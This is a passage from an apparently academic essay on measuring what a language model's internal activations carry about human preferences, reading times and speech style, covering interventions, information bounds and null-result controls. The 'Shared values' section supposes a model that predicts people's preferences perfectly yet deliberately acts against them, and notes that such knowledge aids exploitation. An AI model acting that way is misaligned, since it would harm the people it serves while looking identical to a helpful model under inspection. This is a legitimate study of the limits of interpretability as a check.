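The last three interventions moved the activations by nearly the same amount but produced very different text. Replacing the middle layers gave reasonably varied text in Priya's style. Replacing all layers produced repetitions such as "three months, three months, three months", and replacing the late layers gave the most repetitive text. In a control where both runs contained identical tokens, the shifts at layer 28 were smaller but had the same pattern, so the copied words do not fully explain the shifts.

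This small experiment used one model, one pair of characters, one question and ten short answers per condition. Priya's typical words include "um" and "oh no", so a breakdown in the text could be mistaken for her style. But the experiment shows that a similar internal position can accompany quite different behaviour.

A failed intervention isn't conclusive either. When Sun and colleagues pushed the activations of a single late layer towards a target, the model's next step moved them back by almost the same distance, and the change did not build up. A researcher who saw no lasting effect might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information. Very large changes can lead to the opposite error, because they can produce activations that never occur in normal use. Even a successful intervention shows only that the model uses a feature. To learn whether people use it too, a researcher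 has to change the stimulus, as Daube and colleagues did when they exaggerated particular features of the faces they showed.

### Shared values

A model can share a great deal of information with people's preferences without sharing their values, even if it predicts those preferences perfectly. Suppose two models are identical up to their last step, and both predict perfectly which of two actions a person would prefer. The first then takes the preferred action, and the second takes the other one. Before the last step, both models have the same activations, which share the same information with people's preferences, usable or otherwise, so no measurement of those layers could tell the helpful model from the harmful one.

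This is also true in ordinary cases. A fraudster who knows what a victim hopes for and fears is more effective than one who doesn't. Accurate knowledge of human preferences makes a system better at both satisfying and exploiting them. The system's values depend on how those preferences affect its choices, and testing that requires looking at its behaviour, including in situations where it would benefit from acting against people.

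Information about preferences is still necessary for some kinds of good behaviour. Suppose people prefer each of two actions half of the time, and a model takes the preferred one 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Its actions then carry 0.531 bits about the preferences. The activations that produce those actions must carry at least as much, by the data-processing inequality. If the activations carried only 0.01 bits, the model could choose correctly at most about 56% of the time. Good behaviour that follows a fixed rule, such as never helping anyone build a bomb, doesn't need this information because the right action doesn't depend on what the person wants.

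### The case for a low value

The measure may be most useful for finding out what a model lacks, because a high value has many possible explanations, including confounds and information the model doesn't use. A usable value near zero has fewer explanations, provided the researcher can show that the method would have detected a real effect.

In the face study, shape predicted people's ratings but texture did not, although the people, trials and kind of regression were the same. Noisy ratings or too few trials would have affected both, so texture's failure to predict the ratings is fairly strong evidence that they did not depend on it, at least in a way that a linear predictor could detect.

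A study of reading could use similar controls. Suppose a layer appears to have no usable information about how long people take to read each word. The researcher first checks that the reading times are reliable, then runs the same analysis on invented times that correlate at 0.3 with a linear function of the real activations. If the analysis recovers about 0.068 bits from the invented times and almost nothing from the real ones, the layer probably lacks a linear effect of that size. Reporting an upper limit, such as "below 0.01 bits", is better than reporting only that the result was not significant.

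Such a result applies only to the layers, positions and predictors that the researcher tried. A linear predictor can miss information that the next layer could easily make available. The evidence is stronger when flexible predictors also fail and no layer does better. Suppose people's preferences between two replies passed the same tests for reliability and sample size, but no layer of a model gave usable information about them. The model would then probably not be using information about those preferences when it generated text.
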